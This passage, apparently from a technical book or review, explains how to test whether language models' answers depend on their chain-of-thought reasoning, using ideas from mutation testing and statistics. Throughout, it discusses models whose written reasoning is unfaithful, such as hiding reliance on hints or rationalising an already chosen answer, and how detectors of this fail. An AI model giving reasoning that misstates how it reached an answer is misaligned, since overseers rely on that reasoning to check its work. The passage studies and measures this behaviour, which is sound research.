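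They instead estimate the probability of a kill. If the rule records a kill in *k* of *N* random draws, and all probabilities are treated as equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *N* − *k*) distribution for that probability. With 45 kills in 100 draws, its mean is 46/102, or about 0.45. They average these distributions over many resampled sets of networks, and allow a third verdict for mutants that are neither likely to be killed nor likely to survive. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) also replaces the yes-or-no kill with a probability, estimated separately for each test input.

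A rule based on average accuracy has another odd property, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, demonstrated on handwritten digits. A mutant killed by 800 test images could survive 900, because the extra images diluted the difference. They propose testing each input separately with *Fisher's exact test*, which compares two sets of counts. If 17 of 20 original networks classify an image correctly and 11 of 20 mutants do, the p-value is 0.082 and the image doesn't kill the mutant. With 18 against 11, it is 0.031 and the image does. (The formula they print gives only the probability of the exact counts observed, about 0.034 in the first case. The p-value also includes the less likely outcomes.)

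### The baseline flip rate

Testing one edited trace is most like testing one input this way. The model stays fixed and the randomness comes from sampling its text, so each repetition requires generating a new continuation instead of running training again. *UAMTERS* (2026), which tests object detectors for robots, likewise runs the original and the mutant repeatedly and looks for a significant difference.

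The *baseline flip rate* is how often the answer changes when the model resamples from an unedited trace. To measure it, the experimenter cuts the unedited trace where the edit would end and lets the model continue from there, with the same settings as in the edited runs. Keeping the whole trace and resampling only the final answer would understate this rate and make regenerated continuations look more sensitive to the edit than they are.

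Suppose 12 of 100 resamples of the unedited pens trace give an answer other than the original 19, and 20 of 100 do after an edit. The edit seems to make a different answer more likely, but a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.12. The next table shows the result for the same rates with four times as many samples.

| Samples of each trace | Changed without the edit | Changed with the edit | 95% interval for the difference (points) | p-value |
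|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 20 | −2 to 18 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 48 | 80 | 3 to 13 | 0.002 |

The first result doesn't show that the edit had no effect, since the interval includes differences as large as 18 points. If the true rates are 12% and 20%, an experiment with 100 samples of each trace will find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 330 samples of each. Von Recum and colleagues took eight continuations per edited trace. With eight samples of each trace, an edit would have to change at least five answers to reach significance, even if the baseline answers never changed. Their aim was to estimate an average over many traces, and eight samples per trace can be enough for that.

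The baseline also depends on which answer counts as the original. In the example, 88% of unedited runs give 19. If the other 12% all give 21, two random runs disagree with probability 1 − (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 21%. An experiment that compares one sampled answer before the edit with one after it would therefore record a change in about a fifth of cases even if the edit did nothing. Using the most common answer as the reference lowers this to 12%.

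Some experimenters avoid random variation by always taking the most probable next word, as Xu and colleagues did in their medical audit. This makes runs repeatable, but a model that gives 19 a slightly higher probability than 21 may still switch answers after a trivial change in wording. With this method, harmless edits, or random ones like those in ICE, are a better baseline than resampling.

### Pairs, clusters and many tests

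Most studies use many questions, and some questions produce unstable answers with or without an edit. Comparing the edited and baseline runs on the same questions removes much of this variation. *McNemar's test* makes this comparison and excludes questions whose answer changed in both runs or in neither. The remaining questions are those whose answer changed only after the edit (*b* questions) and those whose answer changed only in the baseline run (*c* questions). If the edit has no effect, each remaining question is equally likely to fall in either group.

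Suppose 100 questions are each run once per condition, and 12 answers change at baseline and 20 after the edit. If 10 questions changed in both conditions, then 10 changed only after the edit (*b*) and 2 only at baseline (*c*), and the exact version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If only 2 changed in both, *b* is 18 and *c* is 10, and the p-value is about 0.18. The totals differ by 8 in both cases, but in the first case almost all the baseline changes are on questions that also change after the edit, so the difference is stronger evidence that the edit had an effect.

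Results from several edits to one trace are likely to be correlated, because a model that ignores one step of an easy problem will probably ignore the others too. If each trace supplies *m* answers with a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Suppose each group of 400 answers contains eight answers from each of 50 traces, with a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 3.1, so each group is equivalent to about 129 independent answers, and the p-value of 0.002 rises to about 0.08. An experimenter can avoid the problem by calculating one rate per question and comparing those rates. Resampling a single trace 400 times can establish what an edit does to that trace, but not what edits do on other questions.

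Testing many edits also produces false kills. If 40 edits have no effect and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the experimenter should expect two false kills on average, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Even the result with 400 samples would then miss the threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false kills among all the kills declared. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with 0.05 × *i*/40. A p-value of 0.002 would pass if it ranked second or later, where the limit is at least 0.0025.

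The 2025 proposal by Kim and colleagues needs a correction of this kind. It counts a mutant as killed if any one input reaches significance, so a large enough test set could kill a mutant by chance. Their rule guarantees that adding tests never undoes a kill, even a false one.

These corrections matter when a researcher wants to identify the particular steps an answer depends on. To estimate just the average effect of an operator, the researcher need only subtract the baseline rate from the edited rate and report an interval for the difference.

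### A changed answer or a changed probability

A yes-or-no measure doesn't show how much an edit changed the probabilities of the model's answers. Suppose one edit lowers the probability of the answer 19 from 98% to 60%, and another lowers it from 51% to 49%, with 21 as the only alternative. If the experimenter records only the most probable answer, the first edit survives and the second counts as a kill, although the first had a much larger effect.

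Measuring the fall in probability solves this problem. If the model has to answer immediately after the edited trace, a single calculation gives the probability of each short answer without sampling error. This requires access to the model's word probabilities, which are available for open-weight models but not for every commercial one. A yes-or-no measure needs only the text of the answer.

When the model regenerates the rest of the trace, access to the probabilities helps less. The probability of 19 then depends on every continuation the model might write, so the experimenter has to sample continuations anyway. The share of samples that end in 19 estimates that probability, and calculating it requires only the sampled text. With 400 samples and a true probability of 80%, the estimate will usually be within about 4 points.

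Probabilities have drawbacks too. Almost any edit shifts them slightly, so a researcher still needs harmless edits to judge which shifts are meaningful. The model may also divide its probability between "19", "nineteen" and "19 pens", so an edit that changes only the preferred format could look like an effect on the answer. Users see the answer, not its probability, so the yes-or-no measure is the relevant one for some purposes. When both measures are available, reporting both takes little extra work.

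### When a judge compares the answers

A program can compare two numerical answers if it can find them in the text. It should record unreadable answers separately from changed ones, since unreadable answers may explain o4-mini's high necessity scores. Free-form answers are harder to compare because two differently worded explanations may mean the same thing. For these, researchers need a *kill detector*, usually another language model or a similarity measure, to decide whether the answer has changed.

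*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) used both methods to test systems that look up documents before answering, comparing numerical answers exactly and having a language model judge free-form ones. To test the judge's stability, they kept the answers fixed and repeated its final verdict five times on 100 cases. All five verdicts agreed in 94 cases, and the majority matched the original verdict in 97.

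A stable judge can still be wrong, so two researchers labelled 100 random cases by hand. Each agreed with the judge 93% to 95% of the time. In seven of the eight disputes over whether two answers were equivalent, the judge had missed a difference, usually in detail or precision, such as "late 2023" versus "September 12, 2023". Only 4% of the sample contained violations, the faults the system was meant to find, compared with 9.1% of all cases. The sample is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the judge detects violations.

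In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) calibrated their detector more explicitly. They planted defects in class diagrams, which show the concepts in a software system and how they relate, and asked language models to list the problems. The detector converts the description of the planted defect and each reported problem into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It records a kill if any reported problem is similar enough to the defect.

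Delcourt and colleagues chose the threshold by hand-labelling 209 responses, all from GPT-5 mini. The best setting was a similarity of 0.55, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.95. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they were measured on the same responses used to set the threshold. The detector may also work less well on another model's wording.

With this detector, the overall kill rate was 82.4%. If its precision and recall were the same on the full set, the true rate would be 0.824 × 0.86/0.95, or about 75%. But precision depends on how common real kills are, and the labelled responses may have contained a different share of them. It is safer to use the false-alarm rate, the share of real survivors that the detector records as kills:

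true kill rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If half of the 209 responses were real kills, the reported precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 15%. The corrected kill rate is then (0.824 − 0.155)/(0.95 − 0.155), or about 84%. With the same precision and recall, the correction can therefore lower the score by 8 points or raise it by 2, depending on the share of real kills in the calibration set. A study that reports a detector's accuracy should also report that share.

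False alarms matter most when real changes are rare, as they often are in reasoning checks. If 100 of 1,000 edits change the answer, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 45 others, so the score is 14% instead of 10%. If only 30 edits change the answer, the score is 7.7% instead of 3%.

Running the same detector on the baseline samples removes most of this error. The false alarms appear in both conditions and cancel, so a true difference of 8 points is measured as 8 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 7.2. The correction works only if the detector makes the same errors in both conditions. After an edit, a model may write "19, although the working above contains a mistake", and a judge might wrongly count the extra remark as a new answer. The judge should therefore see only the final answers, without knowing which one followed an edit.

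Researchers must decide what a detector should count, because correcting for its error rates doesn't settle that. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three detectors to the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the model's answer, to see how often the trace acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of traces, the same search backed by a panel of language models found it in 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under the second method and seventh under the third. Young attributes the gap to different standards, since a trace can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer. Researchers comparing free-form answers must also decide in advance what counts as a change, for example whether "about 20" is a change from 19.

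## Whether the score measures what it is meant to measure

Even after an experimenter removes the equivalent and trivial edits, allows for random changes and calibrates the judge, the score may still be a poor guide to whether the model's answers depend on its reasoning. To find out, they have to compare the score with evidence that doesn't come from mutants.

### Mutants and real bugs

Software engineers can use records of past bugs to check whether mutants resemble real faults. Andrews and colleagues (2005) compared mutants with known faults in programs that had large pools of tests, and concluded that the two were similar. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so a test suite judged only on planted faults would look worse than it was.

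In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied whether the coupling effect between simple and complex faults holds for real bugs. They collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they made pairs of test suites that differed only in one test that exposed the bug. A bug is *coupled* to a mutant if that test also kills the mutant and the other tests do not.

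Just and colleagues found that common mutation operators produced a coupled mutant for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger operators, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants. Test suites that detected more mutants also detected more bugs, independently of code coverage. Coverage could have explained this link, since a test that runs more code tends to kill more mutants and expose more bugs, but in 258 of the 480 pairs of suites, the extra test did not increase statement coverage.

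At Google, Petrović and colleagues did a similar analysis of 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, their system would have reported a surviving mutant that the developer's later test killed. They inspected 50 of the other bugs and found that stronger or additional operators might have helped with 27, but no obvious operator would have helped with the other 23. They conclude that mutation testing helps check whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm. Reasoning traces can have the same kind of fault, as in the question about ducks and eggs, where the trace followed the wrong plan with correct arithmetic.

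Coupling doesn't guarantee that a developer who sees the mutant will find the bug. Suppose the delivery fee should also apply to an order of exactly 50, but the code says `price < 50`. A mutant that lowers the threshold to 49 survives tests with orders of 20 and 80. The test that exposes the bug, an order of 50 that should cost 55, kills the same mutant in the corrected code, so the bug and the mutant are coupled. But a developer who sees the mutant before anyone has noticed the bug might test an order of 49, which kills the mutant without exposing the bug. Petrović and colleagues accept that coupling is a valid measure only if tests written for mutants are about as effective as other tests.

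### Test suite size as a confounder

Even if most bugs have a coupled mutant, the mutation score can still be a poor predictor of how many bugs a suite will find. Larger suites kill more mutants and find more bugs. Suppose suites of 10 tests kill 50% of mutants and find 20% of bugs on average, while suites of 100 tests kill 90% and find 60%. Across these suites, the score and the number of bugs found will rise together. But if 100-test suites that score 92% find no more bugs than those that score 88%, the score predicts bugs no better than the number of tests alone.

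Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that mutation score correlates only weakly with real fault detection once test suite size is controlled. They also found that the suites with the highest scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Improving a suite's score is therefore worthwhile, but a small difference between two scores is weak evidence about which suite is better.

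The correlation may be weak because most mutants have little to do with any real bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault, and the rest still count towards the score.

The correlation also depends on whether suites or models are being compared. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined tests written by language models. Among suites of the same size, the mutation score correlated only weakly with the detection of real bugs, and more weakly still when the suites came from the same model. Averaging each model's suites gave a correlation of 0.70 for suites of three tests, but only 0.35 with a normalised version of the score. The score may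 therefore be better for comparing how well models write tests than for comparing individual suites.

Some researchers reject mutants altogether as a substitute for real faults. In *Using controlled numbers of real faults and mutants*, Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018) found that reordered test suites took longer to detect real faults than to detect mutants, and concluded that mutants are not a surrogate for real faults. Luo and colleagues got a similar result until they removed the trivial and subsumed mutants, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about which mutants to count.

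### Bugs written by language models

Most of this evidence concerns bugs written by people. Hamidi and colleagues collected hard faults from code written by language models. Test suites built for the mutation score triggered 32.2% of these faults, compared with 32.9% for statement coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage. They suggest that mutants do not couple with the mistakes language models make. The best evidence for this is that the suites built for the mutation score did no better than those built for coverage, since low detection rates are to be expected on faults selected for their difficulty.

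A test that triggers a fault detects it only if the test also checks for the right result, and on average the suites detected just 1% to 2% of the faults. A language model had written the tests for the faulty code, and models doing this tend to write tests that treat the code's current output as correct. Suppose the delivery function wrongly charges a fee of 6, and a test based on its behaviour checks that `total(20)` returns 26. The test kills the wrong-sign mutant but passes on the buggy code. A suite can achieve a perfect mutation score while every expected value is wrong, because the score is measured against the original program. Hiding the code and writing the expected results from the task description improved detection by about 6.6% on average.

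Tests that edit a reasoning trace have a similar problem. The experimenter checks whether the answer changes from the model's original one, but has no independent record of how the model reached that original answer. In software, a developer who fixes a bug leaves evidence of what was wrong. To validate a reasoning check, researchers have to find or construct a substitute for that evidence, then make sure the check is not just tracking another property of the models or questions.

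### Accuracy as a confounder

A model's accuracy can distort a reasoning check, much as the size of a test suite distorts a mutation score. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) showed in *Chain-of-thought unfaithfulness as disguised accuracy* that scores based on whether reasoning changes a model's answer largely track the model's accuracy (cited in Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*).

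Some of this relationship is a matter of arithmetic. Let *a* be a model's accuracy without reasoning and *b* its accuracy with reasoning. The model must be right both times on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions, and on those its answer does not change. Therefore:

|*a* − *b*| ≤ share of answers that change ≤ 2 − *a* − *b*

In the 2023 experiments, the model's accuracy on the easy science questions was 96% with or without reasoning, so at most 8% of its answers could change. On the algebra problems, accuracy was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so at least 15% of its answers changed. The model would therefore have seemed less dependent on reasoning for the science questions even if it had used its reasoning in the same way on both sets.

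A model that already knows the answer may need its trace less, in which case its lower score reflects a real difference in dependence. But if a researcher uses the score to rank models by faithfulness, the ranking may mostly reflect their ability. Comparing models on questions they answer equally well without reasoning would remove much of this effect.

### Editing what a model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, constructed cases in which they could say which of two explanations was unfaithful. Their method, *Causal Diagnosticity*, relies on *knowledge editing*, which changes a fact that a model uses while trying to leave the rest of its knowledge alone. It works as follows:

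1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two copies of a model. Edit one so that it treats her as a researcher, and the other so that it treats her as a lawyer.
2. Both copies should now answer "No", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation for each copy. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.
4. Use a faithfulness metric to score both explanations with the first copy. The metric succeeds if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score.

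Let *n* be the number of pairs, and let *F*(*u*) and *F*(*v*) be the metric's scores for the faithful and the unfaithful explanation in a pair. Then:

diagnosticity = (1/*n*) Σ [*F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*)]

The bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A metric that is correct on 560 of 1,000 pairs has a diagnosticity of 0.56, and random choice should score about 0.5.

The other tasks also keep the answer fixed while changing the reason for it. In the analogy task, "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany" holds because both cities are capitals, and also because each is a city in its country. One of the two models has altered facts about capitals, so it can use only the second reason. In the counting task, two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. After an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two. The last task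 uses questions that need several facts, and changes one of those facts.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics. Four are the 2023 tests of early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens. *CC-SHAP*, by Parcalabescu and Frank, compares how much each part of the question contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. *Counterfactual Edits* inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. *Simulatability* measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer.

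In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava conclude that performance varies across tasks and models, and that filler tokens did best overall. In an earlier draft, they concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance, and described paraphrasing as the most reliable, with results significantly above 0.5 in five of eight combinations of task and model. The table averages the draft's results for the five metrics applied to chains of thought.

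| Metric | Qwen 2.5, average of four tasks | Gemma 2, average of four tasks | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Filler tokens | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.32–0.94 |

On the fact-checking questions, the filler tokens metric scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.28 for Gemma. A score of 0.28 is well below chance, so for Gemma the metric regularly rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful. A researcher who validated the metric on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

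Both versions also conclude that continuous metrics generally do better than yes-or-no metrics. In the draft, the yes-or-no form of early answering scored 0.03 on fact-checking for Qwen, against 0.75 for the continuous form. But the formula counts a tie as a failure, and a metric with only two possible values produces many ties. If such a metric called each explanation faithful at random with probability *q*, it would succeed in only *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs, which is never more than 0.25. A baseline of 0.5 is therefore too high for yes-or-no metrics, and the formula would be easier to interpret if it gave half credit for ties.

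### Whether the edited models reason as intended

Causal Diagnosticity depends on the edits. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava used *in-context editing*, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A model told that Rihanna is a researcher may still answer partly from what it learned in training.

As a check, they measured which explanation the edited model found less surprising. This was the supposedly faithful one almost always on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogy task. The highest result in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma, comes from the analogy task, where it is least clear that the labels are right.

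Failed edits move a good metric's score towards chance. Suppose the edits work in a share *s* of the pairs, and the metric is correct in a share *d* of those and favours each explanation equally often in the rest. Its observed diagnosticity is *sd* + (1 − *s*)/2. With *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.8, this is 0.68 rather than 0.8.

The draft also contains results for MEMIT, a method that edits the model's weights. Zaman and Srivastava report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two editing methods and conclude that the choice makes little difference. But Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits score almost zero under both methods, and these two points produce most of the correlation. Without them, the correlation on fact-checking falls from 0.91 to about −0.37. The score for filler tokens on these questions falls from 0.82 with in-context editing to 0.46 with MEMIT. This metric's apparent success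 on Qwen may therefore come more from having the new fact in the prompt than from recognising faithful explanations.

This would not be a fair test of dependence even if the edits were perfect. Suppose the edited model bases its answer on whatever explanation it is given, and answers "No" whether the text says that Rihanna is a researcher or a lawyer. An accurate measure of dependence would give both explanations the same high score, so it could not distinguish the faithful one from the unfaithful one. Poor diagnosticity is therefore evidence against treating the metric as a measure of faithfulness, but it does not show whether the metric measures dependence well.

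### Human labels as the standard

Researchers can ask people to identify unfaithful explanations, instead of constructing such explanations themselves. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 traces from four language models, covering logic, factual questions, algebra and biology. Two annotators labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful and gave a reason for each unfaithful label.

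The annotators could not see how the model produced its answers, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. One group of signs suggests that the model wrote the reasoning to justify an answer it had already chosen. The other covers breaks in the reasoning, such as contradictions and irrelevant steps. According to their 2025 preprint, the most common sign was a skipped step, at 24% of the total. But a trace that skips a step can still be an accurate, if incomplete, account of how the model reached its answer.

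The annotators' final agreement was high, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 81 to 97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. But they had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle, so the figure overstates how often two people working separately would agree. Agreement between annotators also would not show that they had identified the model's actual process.

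Shen and colleagues tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces, including several edit-based tests that treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. They report F1 scores, which need a baseline because a detector that labels every trace unfaithful scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of traces that are unfaithful. For the algebra problems, *p* was 22% for Llama 3.1 and 26% for Qwen 2.5. The next table compares the results with this baseline.

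| Method | Llama 3.1, F1 (%) | Qwen 2.5, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Call every trace unfaithful | 36.1 | 41.3 |
| Adding mistakes | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| Early answering | 53.3 | 28.6 |
| Removing steps | 46.2 | 22.7 |
| Paraphrasing | 42.9 | 21.3 |
| Language model judges the whole trace | 67.8 | 73.3 |

The test that adds mistakes did well for both models. The other three edit-based tests beat the baseline for Llama, but for Qwen they did worse than calling every trace unfaithful. Shen and colleagues argue that edit-based tests work best where the answer needs most of the steps, as in algebra.

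A language model used as a judge had the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. This result is less impressive because the judge and the annotators both worked by reading the trace. A judge that looks for skipped steps will agree with people who did the same, even where editing the trace would show that the step made no difference to the answer.

### A metric that points the wrong way

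Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the released labels and compared them with several signals, including the benchmark's own step-removal metric. This metric removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's final answer changes. If *p* is the probability with the full trace and *p*ᵢ is the probability without step *i*, then for a trace of *n* steps:

step-removal score = (1/*n*) Σ |*p* − *p*ᵢ|

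Suppose the pens model gives 19 a probability of 0.95 with the full trace, and 0.90, 0.65 and 0.85 when the experimenter removes the first, second or third step. The changes are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, and the score is their average, 0.15. A higher score is supposed to mean that the trace is more faithful.

Angdembay and colleagues compared the signals with the labels using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two unfaithful traces have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The unfaithful trace has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that faithful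 traces tend to have higher suspicion scores than unfaithful ones.

The step-removal metric had an AUROC of 0.349, with a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.389. Removing steps therefore had a larger effect on traces that the annotators had called unfaithful. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696. None of the metrics did better, although this method is not a usable detector because it requires the correct answers. A prompted judge, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.782 on all 1,303 traces with a full label.

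Wrong answers predict unfaithfulness so well because 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in one, compared with 29% of the faithful traces. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is (1 + *u* − *v*)/2, where *u* and *v* are the shares of unfaithful and faithful traces that have the signal. Here it is (1 + 0.69 − 0.29)/2, or 0.70. A detector that had only learned to recognise mistakes could therefore appear to recognise unfaithful reasoning.

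The 69% depends on the version of the data. In an earlier version, Shen and colleagues counted 389 unfaithful traces, of which 204 (52%) had wrong answers. With those counts, using a wrong answer to predict that a trace is unfaithful would give an AUROC of about 0.64. Angdembay and colleagues also found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers. The maintainers corrected the error in July 2026.

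### Separating correct answers from wrong ones

Angdembay and colleagues controlled for accuracy by analysing correct and wrong answers separately. The table covers the 633 traces for which they had every measure. Answers within each group are either all correct or all wrong, so correctness can't distinguish between traces there, and its AUROC is 0.5 by definition.

| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
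|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, read as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number of steps in the trace | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Prompted judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

On correct answers, the step-removal metric did clearly worse than chance. On wrong answers, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance, although the intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest effect. The judge did better than chance on wrong answers, but less well than on correct ones.

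Angdembay and colleagues suggest that removing steps has little effect when a model truly solved a problem, because it can rederive the answer. A model that wrote its reasoning to fit an answer can't recover as easily, because the answer depends on the text that supports it. The average step-removal scores are consistent with this. Correct answers with faithful traces averaged 0.230, while correct answers with unfaithful traces and both kinds of wrong answer averaged between 0.371 and 0.405.

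A simpler explanation is that the questions differ in difficulty. Some correct answers are lucky guesses on hard problems, and a model that is unsure of its answer will be more likely to change it when a step is missing. Annotators may also be more likely to find gaps in its reasoning. Separating correct answers from wrong ones doesn't control for difficulty. It would be better to compare traces for questions that the model answers correctly at the same rate without any reasoning.

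In a second experiment, Angdembay and colleagues used hints in place of human labels. They took mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly, suggested the correct answer, and kept the traces that reached it without mentioning the suggestion. They compared these with traces for problems the model had solved unaided. The step-removal metric again ranked the two groups in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

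Problem difficulty also confounds this comparison, as they acknowledge. The ordinary traces come from problems the model could solve, which are the ones where it should be able to recover a missing step. The hint labels are noisy too. On a fresh attempt without the hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems on which the hint had supposedly changed its answer, so many of those answers might have changed anyway.

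### What the human labels capture

The judge's advantage and the metric's failure both depend on the labels. If the annotators responded mainly to how convincing a trace seemed, a metric could disagree with them and still be right about the model. They may also have known whether each answer was correct and been more suspicious of the wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues consider this likely, but note that the difference between correct and wrong answers remains when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label. That rules out a problem with the detailed codes, but both labels come from the same annotation process.

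Llama's hidden states provide better support for the labels. Angdembay and colleagues trained a linear probe on them to separate faithful from unfaithful traces among those that ended in wrong answers. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.67 on new traces, while a classifier that used only the text did no better than chance. The annotators' labels therefore seem to reflect something in Llama's hidden states that the text classifier missed. The probe's result for Qwen was not significant. For both models, the hidden states were recorded as the model reread a finished trace, so they may differ from its states when it wrote the answer.

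The evidence against the step-removal metric includes more than human labels. Angdembay and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, who tested related metrics on cases with constructed ground truth and also found AUROCs below chance. Human labels and constructed cases have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone.

### Whether planted unfaithfulness resembles the natural kind

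Constructed cases raise the same question that Just and colleagues asked about mutants. A detector that finds planted unfaithfulness is useful only if it also finds unfaithfulness that occurs naturally. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with probes on two kinds of traces. In the first, they told a model the correct answer and instructed it to write convincing reasoning towards that answer. In the second, a hint had changed the model's answer. They trained a probe to recognise each kind, then applied both probes to the human-labelled traces.

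For Llama, the probe trained on instructed traces had an AUROC of 0.74 on new traces of the same kind but averaged 0.43 on human-labelled traces with wrong answers. The probe trained on hinted traces scored 0.75 on hinted traces and 0.62 on the human-labelled ones. For Qwen, neither kind of probe trained on mathematics problems worked reliably on the human-labelled traces.

Instructed traces are easy to make and to detect, but they seem to be poor substitutes for natural unfaithfulness, much like a mutant with no coupled bug. Hinted traces are better substitutes, at least for Llama, though 0.62 is a modest result. Oddly, the hinted traces all end in correct answers but resemble unfaithful traces that end in wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues do not settle why. Anyone who tests a faithfulness check on planted cases therefore needs to compare them with natural ones before trusting the result.

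### Validating a measure of dependence

Researchers who want to measure only dependence can set an easier standard, because they can build systems whose dependence on a trace is known. In one such system, a program computes the answer from the trace by a fixed rule, so an edit that implies a new answer should change the output every time. The external tool in Somov and colleagues' experiments was a system of this kind, and they measured strong dependence for it.

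At the other extreme, an experimenter could have a model answer from the question alone and attach a trace that the model never sees. Editing that trace should change the answer no more often than resampling does. A check that passes both tests credibly measures dependence in systems at the extremes, but it could still misjudge a language model that corrects some errors and follows others.

By this standard, the step-removal metric may be working well. Angdembay and colleagues read it as a measure of how closely an answer is tied to the text of its trace, and think it may remain useful for that. A model with a high score would no longer give the same answer if someone damaged its trace, which matters for a system that passes its reasoning to another model. Their results give no reason to treat a high score as evidence that the trace is faithful, and on correct answers they give some reason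 to suspect the opposite.

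## How much testing is enough

When a researcher plants a few errors in a trace and the answer rarely changes, they have to decide whether to stop there. Software engineers call a rule for this decision a *test adequacy criterion*. It can be a stopping rule, which determines only whether a set of tests is sufficient, or a measurement from 0 to 1, such as the mutation score. Setting a threshold turns a measurement into a stopping rule.

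### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart set an ambitious standard for such criteria in 1975, as Zhu, Hall and May (1997) recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. They wanted any program that passed an adequate set of tests to be free of errors. A criterion guarantees this if it has two properties:

- It is *reliable* if a program that passes one test set meeting the criterion passes all of them.
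- It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set meeting the criterion reveals it.

A criterion can easily have one property without the other. Suppose the delivery function should charge no fee on an order of exactly 50, but the code charges one whenever `price <= 50`. The criterion "one order below 50 and one above" is reliable because every such pair passes, but it isn't valid because no such pair reveals the error. "Any two orders" is valid because orders of 20 and 50 reveal the error, but it isn't reliable because orders of 20 and 80 don't. "Include an order of 50" has both properties, but only someone who already suspected the error would think of it.

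Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties in general, and researchers turned to more modest standards.

### Adequacy relative to alternatives

DeMillo and colleagues had the idea of judging tests by the alternatives they rule out. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) define adequacy, following Budd and Angluin. A set of tests is adequate for a program, relative to a set of alternative programs, if every alternative that gives the same outputs as the program on all the tests also computes the same function.

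In mutation testing, the alternatives are the mutants. Tests with orders of 20 and 50 killed all six mutants of the delivery function in the earlier table. But a mutant that lowers the threshold from 50 to 49 passes both tests, and only an order between 49 and 50 would kill it. Adding this mutant to the list makes the tests inadequate, although neither the tests nor the program has changed.

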